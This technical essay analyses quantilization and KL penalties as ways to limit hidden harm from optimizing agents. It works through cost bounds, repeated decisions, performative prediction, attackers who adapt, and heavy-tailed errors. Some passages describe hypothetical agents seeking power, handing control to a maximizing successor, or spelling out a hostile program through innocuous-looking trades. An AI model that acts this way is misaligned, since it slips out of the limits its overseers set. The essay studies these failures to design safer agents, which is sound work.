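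Suppose ordinary actions score 1, good actions score 10, and extreme actions score 11 but have a hidden cost of 100. Good actions make up 9.9% of the base distribution and extreme ones 0.1%. The last column replaces the good actions with ordinary ones.

| q | Average true value | Average true value without good actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −8.0 |
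| 0.001 | −89 | −89 |

When good actions are available, q = 0.5 misses most of their benefit and q = 0.001 is disastrous. The average proxy utility again doesn't reveal the danger, since it rises from 10.0 at q = 0.1 to 11 at q = 0.001. Armstrong suggests studying how the scores are distributed before choosing a cutoff, but he acknowledges that nobody can calculate the hidden cost this way.

He also considers accepting every action whose score is within some percentage of the highest. This avoids mediocre actions, but he notes that it is more likely to leave only costly ones. In the example, accepting scores within 10% of the maximum keeps the good actions and gives 9.0, while accepting scores within 5% keeps only the extreme ones and gives −89. This design doesn't cap the density ratio, so the cost bound doesn't apply.

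He also suggests making the task easier. The designer could ask for a single paperclip, cap the utility at one, and give the agent steel, simple machinery and manipulator arms. She can be fairly confident that there is a safe way to make the paperclip, because she can think of one herself, and many similar plans should be safe too. Making the task easier raises s. If one ordinary attempt in ten makes a paperclip, the agent can succeed every time with at most ten times the ordinary risk.

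### Repeated choices

All these figures apply to a single decision. Taylor showed in her first post that an agent that quantilizes repeatedly can lose the guarantee quickly. In her example, an agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. All numbers are equally likely under the base distribution. An agent with q = 0.125 can treat the games separately, naming a number between 0.875 and 1 in each. Or it can quantilize over pairs of numbers, picking a random pair that adds up to at least 1.5.

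The agent that chooses separately keeps the top eighth of the options for each choice, so its pairs fall in a square that contains only 1/64 of all pairs. The agent that chooses jointly keeps the top eighth of all pairs. If the hidden cost lies entirely on pairs in that square, choosing separately incurs 64 times the base distribution's expected cost, while choosing jointly incurs at most 8 times the base distribution's expected cost. Choosing jointly also gives a lower average score, 1.67 instead of 1.875.

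Over T separate decisions, the worst multiple is 1/q^T. If an agent keeps the better half of its options at each of 20 steps, this is 2²⁰, or about a million. Suppose the managers of a factory postpone maintenance on half of all days, at random, and a machine explodes if they postpone it 20 days in a row. The chance of this in any given 20-day period is about one in a million. An agent that scores higher by postponing, and uses q = 0.5 every morning, only doubles the probability of postponing each day, but that raises it from one half to 1, so the agent postpones all 20 times and the machine explodes.

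Weaker selection soon stops helping if the agent makes many choices. An agent that writes 256 tokens one at a time, discarding only the worst tenth of the probability at each step, could make some texts about 500 billion times more likely. Similarly, according to a reply to the same forum question about cutting off the top, 100 actions at the 99th percentile are not a 99th-percentile policy. The agent soon reaches situations that ordinary behaviour never produces, and the usual guarantee no longer applies. According to the same reply, moderation at each step might still have other benefits that nobody yet understands.

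The designer can restore the factor of 1/q by quantilizing once over complete policies, where a policy specifies what the agent will do in every situation. Carey describes his multi-step tasks in this way. But on a long task, such an agent can improve only slightly on imitation. In 100 copies of Taylor's game, an agent that uses q = 0.1 in each game averages 0.95 per game, while imitation averages 0.5. An agent that quantilizes once over all the games with the same q averages only about 0.55 with 100 games and about 0.505 with 10,000. Luck mostly evens out over many games, so even the best tenth of ordinary sequences are only slightly better than average.

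Choosing separately with a larger q has the same limit. To keep the overall multiple below 1,000, an agent with 20 decisions must accept the top 71% of the base distribution at each one. With 1,000 decisions, it must accept the top 99.3%, which is almost imitation.

### When costs add up

Taylor considers an assumption that removes this problem. Suppose the total hidden cost is the sum of the costs of the individual actions:

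c(a₁, a₂) = c′(a₁) + c′(a₂).

Quantilizing separately multiplies each term's expected value by at most 1/q, so it also multiplies the expected total by at most 1/q. In the game with two numbers, the worst multiple falls from 64 to 8, and adding more games doesn't raise it. The total can still grow with the number of decisions, but it also grows under ordinary behaviour.

The assumption suits harms such as wasted steel, where each day's waste does the same damage whatever happened on other days. It excludes the exploding machine, where no single postponement is harmful. Taylor warns that assuming additive costs can be very dangerous, and gives an extreme example. An AI buys or sells one Google share every minute, and under the base distribution buying and selling are equally likely. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs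 the resulting file as a program. If the AI's trades encode a hostile superintelligence, the computer will run it.

Under the base distribution, each trade in that sequence had a probability of one half. An agent that makes exactly these trades therefore has a density ratio of only 2 at each step, and the additive assumption implies that it is at most twice as costly as random trading. Yet random trading would almost never produce the whole program. Taylor's example shows that an agent can satisfy a condition on costs and still be plainly unsafe. She doesn't claim that quantilizing decisions separately would lead to this outcome, and she thought that doing so is usually harmless. She left it as an open question what condition would permit separate quantilization while forbidding the agent that spells out the program.

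The answer may depend partly on what the agent scores at each step. In a forum exchange about repeated quantilization, a sceptic imagined an AI whose overriding aim is to turn off the stars. No single ordinary action would do that, but if the AI rates each small action by how far it advances the aim, a long series of ordinary-looking actions could. The agent in the proposal under discussion would instead plan over short intervals and score each plan by how good the user judges the situation to be at the end of the interval. In chess, it would repeatedly steer towards positions that the user considers good but could reach only with luck. This removes the distant aim but relies heavily on the user's judgement, and the sceptic suspected that people would misjudge a large share of a strong computer's best moves.

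### Costs that depend on the situation

Additive costs don't capture how one action changes the setting for the next. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) uses a less restrictive model, the Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, nonnegative penalty. The hidden cost of a history is the average of its penalties over time, usually with less weight on later steps.

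This model compares how much time two policies spend in each state. A policy's occupancy of a state is the expected share of time that it spends there, with the same weights on earlier and later steps. The designer assumes that the average penalty under a reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, is at most η. As with single actions, the worst penalty falls entirely on one state, here the one where the agent's occupancy is the largest multiple of the reference policy's. If that multiple is R, the agent's guaranteed value is

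average reward − η × R.

This is the earlier formula E_p[U] − kR, with states in place of actions. The best policy usually has no simple description as a top fraction, because the agent can't choose its occupancies freely. It may have to pass through other states to reach a profitable one.

In an earlier essay, Kosoy proved that if the weight on each successive step shrinks by a constant factor, at least one optimal policy depends only on the present state, not on the time step or the history. That policy may have to randomize, which an ordinary maximizer in such a process never needs to do. She also proved that if the reference policy depends only on the present state, the guaranteed value approaches a finite limit as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. A longer horizon therefore doesn't destroy this guarantee, although it does destroy the guarantee when the worst multiple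 is 1/q^T.

Kosoy then shows how to compute a best policy exactly using a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The program finds the share of time that the agent should spend taking each action in each state to maximize the guaranteed value, with one constraint for each place where the adversary could put the penalty. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so in this setting quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than maximizing.

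The factory shows what the designer has to put into the model. If a state records only whether the managers postponed maintenance today, the reference policy spends half its time in each state. An agent that always postpones has a worst multiple of 2, and the model misses the explosion just as the additive assumption does. Now let the state record how many days in a row the managers have postponed maintenance, up to "20 or more". In the long run, the multiples are:

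| Agent's schedule | Days with maintenance postponed | Worst multiple R |
|---|---|---|
| services the machine every third day | 67% | 2.7 |
| every fifth day | 80% | 6.4 |
| every tenth day | 90% | 102 |
| never | 100% | about 1 million |

The agent can now postpone maintenance more often than the managers do while keeping a useful guarantee, and the formula heavily penalizes an agent that never services the machine. But the designer had to know that long gaps might matter before she could add the count of days. She also has to know how actions change the state and how often the reference policy visits each state. In the share-trading example, the state would have to include the contents of the file, which could take about 2^1,000,000 forms. With that many states, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of states would still take too long.

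## Costs that change in response to the policy

The cost bound compares a quantilizer with ordinary behaviour in the same world, but putting the quantilizer to work may change that world. Let c_p be the hidden-cost function that holds while the agent follows policy p. The proof of the bound then gives

E_p[c_p] ≤ (1/q) × E_γ[c_p].

The designer measured k before the agent started work, so she knows how much hidden harm ordinary actions did in the old world. Premise 3 is that E_γ[c_p] is still at most k, meaning that someone who took ordinary actions in the new world would do hidden harm of at most k on average.

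The bound holds even if an adversary reacts to the agent's policy, as long as the cost function he picks averages at most k under the base distribution γ. The minimax game already lets him move second, so he knows q, the ranking and γ when he picks the cost function that hurts the agent most. The bound can fail when the agent's policy gives him new choices that average more than k.

The adversary may see the policy but not the random draw. If he could wait until the factory's 0.5-quantilizer had drawn a plan, he could put a cost of 10 on that plan. Each such cost function averages 1 under γ, yet the agent would lose 10 every time instead of 2 on average. This restriction matters when a rival sees the agent's orders before they go through, but not for a worn machine, which can't react to the draw.

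### Guessing passwords

Suppose a website draws each password uniformly from a million strings, and an attacker can make 1,000 guesses. The hidden cost of a string is 1 if the attacker guesses it and 0 otherwise, so the average cost under the base distribution is 0.001 whichever strings the attacker tries. The designer then switches to a 0.01-quantilizer that prefers memorable strings, so only 10,000 strings remain in use.

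| Attacker | Risk to an ordinary password | Risk to the quantilizer's password |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random guesses | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 guesses among the 10,000 strings | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 guesses among the 10,000 strings | 0.01 | 1 |

The informed attacker with 1,000 guesses reaches the bound exactly, since 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. With 10,000 guesses he always succeeds, so the designer's limit of 0.1 is wrong. She measured k before the average cost under γ rose to 0.01. The general inequality still holds, because the new average gives a bound of 0.01/0.01 = 1.

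The new policy can give him a reason to make more guesses. Suppose the first 1,000 are free, each further guess costs a tenth of a cent, and the account is worth $100 to him. Under the old system, searching all the strings would cost about $500 on average, so he stops at 1,000. Under the new one, he can try the remaining 9,000 strings for at most $9.

Stronger selection makes each well-aimed guess 1/q times as likely to succeed. If the attacker also increases his guesses by a factor of 1/q, the average cost under γ rises to k/q and the worst expected cost to k/q². With a 0.1-quantilizer, he would make 10,000 guesses at 100,000 possible strings, so the risk would be 0.1 instead of the 0.01 that the designer calculated. She can prevent this by locking the account after 1,000 wrong guesses, which keeps the average cost under γ at 0.001 whichever policy she uses, but few adversaries have a budget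 that she can fix so easily.

### When people adapt

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts do the same when they change which roads people take, as do crime predictions when they change where police patrol.

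Some effects of this kind don't threaten the cost bound. A high interest rate that pushes a borrower into default does so whether a loan officer or a quantilizer set it. That harm is already part of the action's cost, and the designer's measurement of ordinary lending includes it.

The premise fails when borrowers learn what the agent looks for and tailor their applications to it. A loan officer who relies on the same information will then approve more bad loans too, so the average cost of ordinary lending rises. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the bank commits to a rule and the applicants respond. The bound still holds if the same number of applicants would have deceived the officer anyway and they only switch to targeting the agent's preferences.

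### Many copies of one agent

Costs can also change when no one adapts, because many copies of the agent make the same choice. Suppose 1,000 factories each send a truck at one of ten hours, and the road jams if more than 300 trucks leave in the same hour. Ordinarily about 100 trucks leave each hour, and nobody is delayed. If every factory uses a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks the hours in the same way, all 1,000 trucks leave in the same hour and the road jams.

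A trial with one factory would not detect the jam, because one more truck in the best hour does no harm. If a jam costs each truck 10, the average hidden cost of an ordinary truck's hour rises from 0 to 1 once every factory uses the agent. The designer measured k as zero and concluded that the agent could do no hidden harm, but the agent now costs every factory 10. Milder selection with q = 0.5 would avoid the jam here by spreading the trucks over five hours, about 200 in each.

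*Embedded Agency* uses copies to show why it is hard to separate an agent from its environment. If two robots run the same program, one might treat its choice as deciding what both do. For the cost bound, the designer should count all the copies' choices as a single action. One joint draw from the top fraction q keeps the factor at 1/q, but separate draws by N copies can raise it to 1/q^N, as separate decisions over many steps can.

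### Successors

A quantilizer may also build or install another optimizer. Demski and Garrabrant argue that quantilization is unlikely to "tile", meaning that an agent passes its way of choosing on to its successors. A quantilizer has "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds a new agent. Its caution comes from how it samples, and the proxy utility doesn't measure caution. A successor that maximizes the proxy will usually score higher than one that quantilizes. Suppose one in ten of the planning programs that people write is a maximizer. A 0.1-quantilizer deciding which program to write could then choose a maximizer every time.

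MIRI's reply that a quantilizer tends to avoid such delegation if it is rare under γ also applies to seizing resources. The amount of protection depends on how rare the action is, on q, and on how often the agent chooses. If managers hand planning over to a maximizing program on one day in 1,000, an agent that uses q = 0.01 each morning could do so with probability 0.1 a day. At that rate, the chance that it has done so at least once within 30 days is 96%, and after that the program makes the choices.

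The cost of the handover also depends on who writes the program. A manager's planning program might waste some steel, whereas a very capable agent could write a far more powerful program that fits the same description. If the designer defines the action as "write a planning program", the action's cost rises when the agent takes over, but its base probability stays the same. The designer can avoid this by treating each complete program as a separate action, since people would almost never write the powerful one. But γ must then be accurate for programs that no person has written.

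An agent can also produce an optimizer without choosing to. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search through a large enough space of possibilities is bound to include some that carry out adversarial strategies. If evaluating a candidate means running it, the harm could happen before the agent draws an action, so the cap on action probabilities would not prevent it.

### Retargetability and power

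*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a different reason to worry about what quantilizers do to the world. In one example, Pac-Man reaches a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Any three different utilities can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and a maximizer survives in four of them because two of the three outcomes require survival.

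Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if swapping the utilities of outcomes can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. Such rules tend to choose outcomes from larger sets. An agent usually needs to survive and keep its options open to reach a larger set, so they describe this as a tendency to seek power.

Their result for quantilizers assumes that the agent chooses from a finite set C of outcomes, or of lotteries over outcomes, and that the base distribution is uniform over C. Let A and B be subsets of C, where B contains n copies of A. This means that n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into part of B, without changing C as a whole or disturbing the other copies. Then, for any utility function, the rearrangements that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A are at least n times as numerous as those that do the opposite. *On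 Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates the definition of a quantilizer to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, but keeps the uniform base.

In Pac-Man, n is 2. The table gives the quantilizer's probability of surviving, depending on where death ranks among the three outcomes. Each rank covers two of the six assignments.

| q | Death ranks first | Death ranks second | Death ranks last | Average |
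|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The average is always 2/3, even for q = 1, which ignores utility. So in this example the tendency to survive comes from the uniform base distribution, and quantilizing does not change it on average.

A uniform distribution over outcomes is very different from ordinary human behaviour, and even from random actions. Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote that randomly turning a steering wheel is not the same as driving to a randomly chosen destination. An agent that can reach any outcome is already very capable.

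The result can fail if the base distribution is not uniform. Suppose the base distribution copies a clumsy player who meets the ghost 98% of the time and reaches each fruit 1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer then survives with probability at most 0.2, so it is more likely to die than to survive under all six assignments. With q = 0.01, it always gets its first choice, so it again survives under four assignments and dies under two.

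The power-seeking result is also compatible with the cost bound. Suppose survival itself does one unit of hidden harm. Under the uniform base, the average cost is 2/3, so the bound is correct but almost useless to the designer. Under the clumsy player's base, the average cost is 0.02, and the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.2. Turner and Tadepalli count the goals for which an agent prefers options that require power, whereas the cost bound limits harm relative to the base distribution γ. An agent can satisfy the bound and still seek power under most goals, either because power-seeking is common in γ or because it does little hidden harm.

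Power still matters for premise 3, because an agent with more power can do more to change the costs of later actions. If the agent controls the local steel supply, an ordinary production plan could leave other factories without steel. The designer's earlier measurement of ordinary plans would not include this harm.

### Quantilizing over whole policies

One repair is to let the agent choose among complete policies and to define each policy's hidden cost so that it includes everyone's reactions. For passwords, the agent would choose a method of drawing passwords instead of a single string. Suppose one organization in 1,000 draws its passwords from the 10,000 memorable strings and attackers always break them, while the others draw from all million strings. The average risk is then about 0.002. A 0.01-quantilizer that prefers memorable methods picks the risky method with probability 0.1, so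 its risk is about 0.10, which is within the bound of 0.2.

This repair requires a record of complete policies and their consequences, and each organization supplies only one observation. The record must also come from comparable deployments, because attackers may ignore memorable passwords at one organization but put much more effort into attacking the method once a million websites use it. The designer also gives up most of the benefit, since the agent uses the ordinary method 90% of the time.

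### Measuring k again after deployment

The designer could instead measure k again once the agent is in use. She would have some people keep making ordinary choices in the changed world and check how much harm those choices do. She loses the agent's advantage on every choice she leaves to them, and each new measurement needs another large sample. If she then adjusts q, the world may change again in response.

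In the uniform case, scores run evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose the average hidden cost under γ is now 0.005/q. The designer starts from imitation, measures k, sets q to √(2k) and measures k again.

| Deployment | k she measured | q she chooses | Guarantee she expects | Actual guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
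| 4 | 0.028 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| in the long run | 0.023 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Her choices of q converge, but the first deployment's guarantee is only half what she expected. The final q is also not quite the best. If she had known how k depends on q, she would have chosen a q of about 0.27 and guaranteed 0.80.

Perdomo and colleagues study the same kind of process for predictive models, which developers often retrain on data that earlier models have influenced. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is counted. The two can differ, as they do in the table.

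They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Specifically, the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model must be less than the curvature of the loss (how sharply it rises away from its minimum) divided by a constant that limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

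The designer can get stuck in the same way. Suppose attackers stay away while q is at least 0.2, which keeps k at 0.005, but invest heavily when q is lower, which raises k to 0.08. She measures 0.005 and sets q to 0.1, then measures 0.08 and raises q to 0.4. The attackers leave, k falls to 0.005, and she returns to 0.1. Her guarantee alternates between 0.15 and 0.79. Staying at q = 0.2 would guarantee 0.875, but she would not stay there, because she would measure k = 0.005 and conclude that she could safely select more strongly.

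Later work relaxes the conditions for stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods, those whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, converges to stability however the data change in response to the model. Where no single model is stable, the methods converge to a stable mixture of models. But stability doesn't make the policy safe, since a designer could settle on a q whose hidden cost is high and steady.

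*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a trade-off in when to deploy a new model. A learner who never deploys one avoids shifting the data but can't reach a stable point, while one who deploys too eagerly may cause shifts that prevent convergence. When costs are hidden, eager deployment also means that people suffer the harm while the designer is still learning about it.

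### Updating the base distribution

Retraining can also change γ. If the designer updates her imitator with records of what the agent did, the agent's choices become part of the base distribution. If she trains it only on a 0.1-quantilizer's actions, the next 0.1-quantilizer can be 100 times as likely as people to take a given action, and the one after that 1,000 times as likely. The bound would still hold relative to the latest base distribution, but that distribution might be far more harmful than human behavior.

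Language models have a related problem. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), repeated training on generated text can make a model lose part of the original distribution, but fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize the process. For a quantilizer, the amount of real data needed depends on q. Suppose a share s of each new training set comes from people and the rest from the agent. If the current base gives an action at most R times its probability among people, the next base gives it at most s + (1 − s)R/q times that probability. Over repeated updates, this bound stops growing only if the agent's share is less than q. With q = 0.1 and 5% of the data from the agent, an action's probability never exceeds 1.9 times the human level in the base, or 19 times in the agent. With 20% from the agent, the bound keeps growing with each update.

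### Small steps from a safe start

In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a more cautious way to respond to feedback. Their method starts from a setting known to be safe and relaxes it gradually. At each step, the designer collects new data under the current setting and estimates the risk of the next one. She adds one margin for sampling error and another, proportional to the size of the step, for people's reactions. She relaxes the setting only as far as she can while keeping this total below her limit. The risk stays within the limit at every setting along the way, with a probability that she chooses in advance.

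In a simulation of credit approvals, the bank automatically accepted applicants whose predicted risk was low enough, and applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that would get them accepted. With 2,000 samples per step, the method kept the rate of the relevant errors within its limit of 0.3 when the margin for applicants' reactions was large enough. Some smaller margins also worked, but the proof doesn't cover them.

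A designer could similarly begin with imitation and lower q in small steps. She would need a fresh sample at every step and an upper limit on how strongly people react. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is typically unknown. Their method also assumes a starting point with no loss, whereas imitation has some hidden cost. If the margins are too large for the available data, the method returns only the safe starting point.

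Like any direct test of the agent, this procedure doesn't rely on the cost bound and covers only harms that the designer can observe. It also assumes that harm grows gradually as the setting changes. In the truck example, lowering q from 0.34 to 0.33 raises the number of trucks leaving in the busiest hour from about 294 to about 303 and causes a jam. The designer couldn't tell from measurements made before the jam that the next small step would cause it.

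## How different assumptions about cost support different penalties

The bound k/q assumes only a limit on the hidden cost's average under the base distribution. A designer may instead know something else, such as how large any single cost can be. Each assumption lets the adversary choose from a different set of cost functions, which changes the worst case and the penalty it justifies for leaving the base distribution. The quantilizer is the best policy under only one of these assumptions.

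### Four limits on hidden cost

A policy p with density ratio r(a) = p(a)/γ(a) has expected hidden cost

E_p[c] = E_γ[r × c].

The designer works out the highest expected cost the policy could have under her assumption, and subtracts it from the policy's average proxy utility. If she assumes that costs are never negative and average at most k under the base distribution, this penalty is k times the largest ratio of the policy's probability density to the base distribution's.

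Suppose instead that the average of c² under γ is at most s². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the root mean squares of its two factors, so

E_γ[r × c] ≤ s × √E_γ[r²] = s × √(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared density ratio minus 1. The adversary reaches this limit by making the cost of each action proportional to its density ratio.

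If all costs lie between 0 and B, then in the worst case every action that the policy p takes more often than the base distribution γ does has a cost of B, and the others have no cost. The expected cost of p then exceeds that of γ by B times the total variation distance between them, which is the total probability that p moves from some actions to others.

The remaining assumption limits an exponential average of the cost, and it leads to the KL penalty that developers use with language models. This penalty is τ × KL(p‖γ), where τ is the penalty per nat of divergence, written earlier as 1/β.

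| Assumption about c under γ | Worst expected cost of policy p | For a q-quantilizer | Most harm one action can do if its base probability is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| never negative, average at most k | k × largest density ratio | k/q | 1,000,000,000 × k |
| average square at most s² | s × √(1 + χ²) | s/√q | about 31,600 × s |
| τ ln E_γ[exp(c/τ)] at most k | k + τ × KL(p‖γ) | k + τ ln(1/q) | about 20.7 × τ + k |
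| between 0 and B | average cost under γ + B × total variation | average cost under γ + B(1 − q) | B |

For costs that are never negative, the assumptions become stronger from top to bottom. A ceiling on costs limits their exponential average, which limits their average square, which limits their average, but the reverse implications do not hold. Stronger assumptions justify weaker penalties. When q falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the worst expected cost rises a hundredfold under a limit on the average and tenfold under a limit on the average square, but by only 4.6τ under the exponential limit.

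The last column shows why. A designer who assumes a limit only on the average cost allows for a very rare action to be enormously harmful, so she needs to cap how often the agent takes it. If she adopts the exponential limit instead, she has already assumed that even a one-in-a-billion action does little harm.

### The adversary behind a KL penalty

The KL penalty comes from a game in which the adversary may choose any cost function but has to pay the agent τ ln E_γ[exp(c/τ)] for it. The agent's result is

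E_p[U] − E_p[c] + τ ln E_γ[exp(c/τ)].

To find his best choice, let Z = E_γ[exp(c/τ)] and define a new distribution γ_c(a) = γ(a) exp(c(a)/τ)/Z, which gives more weight to costly actions. The logarithm of γ_c(a)/γ(a) is c(a)/τ − ln Z. Averaging it over the actions that p takes gives

KL(p‖γ) − KL(p‖γ_c) = E_p[c]/τ − ln Z.

Multiplying by τ gives the adversary's net gain:

E_p[c] − τ ln Z = τ KL(p‖γ) − τ KL(p‖γ_c).

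KL divergence is never negative, so his net gain is at most τ KL(p‖γ). He reaches this bound by choosing c(a) = τ ln r(a), plus any constant, which makes γ_c equal p. The agent's worst result is therefore E_p[U] − τ KL(p‖γ), the usual KL-penalized objective. The table's version follows because if his payment is at most k, the expected cost is at most k + τ KL(p‖γ).

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, use this duality to work out which changes of reward a penalized policy can withstand. For a KL penalty, they are the changes that satisfy

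E_γ[exp(c/τ)] ≤ 1,

which is the exponential limit with k = 0. For any change in this set, the policy's expected reward after the change is at least the value of its penalized objective before the change.

The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so this set excludes every cost function with a positive average under γ. That makes the set less reassuring than it sounds, because the adversary has to balance every hidden harm with hidden benefits elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, an agent crosses a grid to collect a reward while avoiding water. Just before the goal, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for stepping to the goal and raises the reward for stepping towards the water.

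In the factory example with τ = 2, the penalized agent picks plan 10 about 40% of the time, its average proxy utility is 8.53, and its penalized objective is 7.25. The worst permitted change puts costs of 2.75, 1.75 and 0.75 on plans 10, 9 and 8 and gives the others hidden benefits, from 0.25 for plan 7 to 6.25 for plan 1. Every plan is then worth 7.25, the guaranteed value. With the original costs, plan 10 has a cost of 10 and no plan has a hidden benefit. This cost function averages 1 under γ but lies outside the permitted set, and the agent averages only 4.57 against it. To include it, the designer would have to raise k to 5.5, which would lower her guarantee to 1.7. The 0.5-quantilizer guarantees 6 against every non-negative cost function that averages 1 under γ.

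The exponential limit does have one advantage over a limit on net average cost, which allows hidden benefits to offset unlimited harm. In the exponential average, a benefit can at most reduce an action's contribution to zero, so benefits can offset only a limited amount of harm.

Brekelmans and colleagues also show that the same policy can correspond to different adversaries, depending on the divergence and the strength of the penalty. Even for one KL penalty, they find a larger set of permitted changes than earlier researchers derived. An observer therefore can't tell from a policy's mildness which assumption about costs its designer made.

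### The best policy under each limit

The shape of the best policy depends on how much of the limit the adversary uses up by adding one more unit of harm to an action. Under a limit on average harm, this amount per unit of base probability is the same however much harm the action already does. The best policy is then the quantilizer, which multiplies the base probability of every accepted action by the same factor. Under a limit on average squared harm, the amount rises in proportion to the harm already there, and the best policy takes only actions that score above a threshold t, with density ratios proportional to U(a) − t. Under the exponential limit, the amount and the density ratio both grow exponentially with the score.

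A ceiling on costs produces behavior that is hardly mild. With B = 2.5, the factory agent draws an ordinary plan and keeps it if its score is within 2.5 of the highest score. Otherwise it runs plan 10, so it picks plan 10 in 80% of cases.

When scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 under γ, three of the assumptions give the following guarantees. The assumptions are an average cost of at most 0.005, a root mean square cost of at most 0.018, and the exponential limit with τ = 0.1 and k = 0.

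| Policy | Average proxy utility | Largest density ratio | Guarantee from the average | Guarantee from the average square | Guarantee from the exponential limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.95 | 10 | **0.90** | 0.892 | 0.720 |
| ratio proportional to U − 0.9 | 0.967 | 20 | 0.867 | **0.90** | 0.717 |
| KL penalty with τ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.859 | **0.770** |
| best-of-10 | 0.909 | 10 | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.769 |

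Each column rests on a different assumption, so guarantees can only be compared within a column. Each of the first three policies is best under its own assumption, but sometimes by very little. With a limit on the average square, a quantilizer with q of about 0.07 guarantees 0.896, almost as much as the best policy. How strongly the agent selects can matter more than which kind of mildness it uses.

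Whether quantilizing does better than best-of-n also depends on how departure from γ is measured. If the largest density ratio is fixed at 10, the quantilizer has the highest proxy utility, as the optimality theorem implies. If the KL divergence is instead fixed at the 0.1-quantilizer's 2.30 nats, a KL-penalized policy and best-of-26 both reach a proxy utility of about 0.963, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer. However, they make the top actions 27 and 26 times as likely as under γ, respectively, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer.

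### How little KL a rare disaster costs

The KL divergence is an average of log density ratios, so a huge ratio on an action that the agent rarely takes adds little to it. Suppose an agent raises the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a hundred and scales down everything else in proportion. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats.

The change makes the disaster 10 million times as likely, but at τ = 0.1 the KL penalty for the change is 0.015, however much damage the disaster does. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has ln(1/q) = 0.15, so it can make the disaster at most 1.16 times as likely.

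If the proxy is bounded, an agent that exactly maximizes the KL-penalized objective has a cap on its density ratio, as a quantilizer does. The ratio for an action a is exp(U(a)/τ) divided by the average of exp(U/τ) under γ. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the ratio is never more than exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. If the scores are also uniformly distributed under γ, the maximum at that τ is about 10, because many ordinary actions also score well and raise the average.

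That cap applies only to the exactly optimal policy. Any other policy lowers the objective by τ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. In the uniform case, suppose training produces the optimal policy except that it takes one top-scoring, one-in-a-billion action 1% of the time. The objective falls from 0.770 to 0.757, a drop of less than 2%. A training run that stops this close to the optimum would normally count as a success. The cap also doesn't apply if a designer sets a fixed KL budget and lets the agent use it in any way. The policies that Cohen and colleagues found near a learned imitator exploit a budget of this kind.

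### When errors have heavy tails

If the proxy has no upper limit, even exact optimization can fail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

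The construction raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to x/t, so these scores contribute at least x to the average. The divergence is roughly (x/t) × ln(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of scores above t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose ordinary actions score above t with probability 1/t³. To add at least 10 to the average, the agent can raise the probability of scores above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. The resulting policy has a KL divergence from γ of about 0.0003 nats. If the high scores come from errors and the true utility has a light tail, almost none of the gain is real, because a policy so close to γ can improve the true utility only slightly.

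A heavy-tailed cost has an infinite exponential average for every τ, so the assumption behind the KL penalty in the earlier table fails however strong the penalty is. Such a cost can still have a finite average, as it does in the example, and the bound k/q then still applies to a quantilizer.

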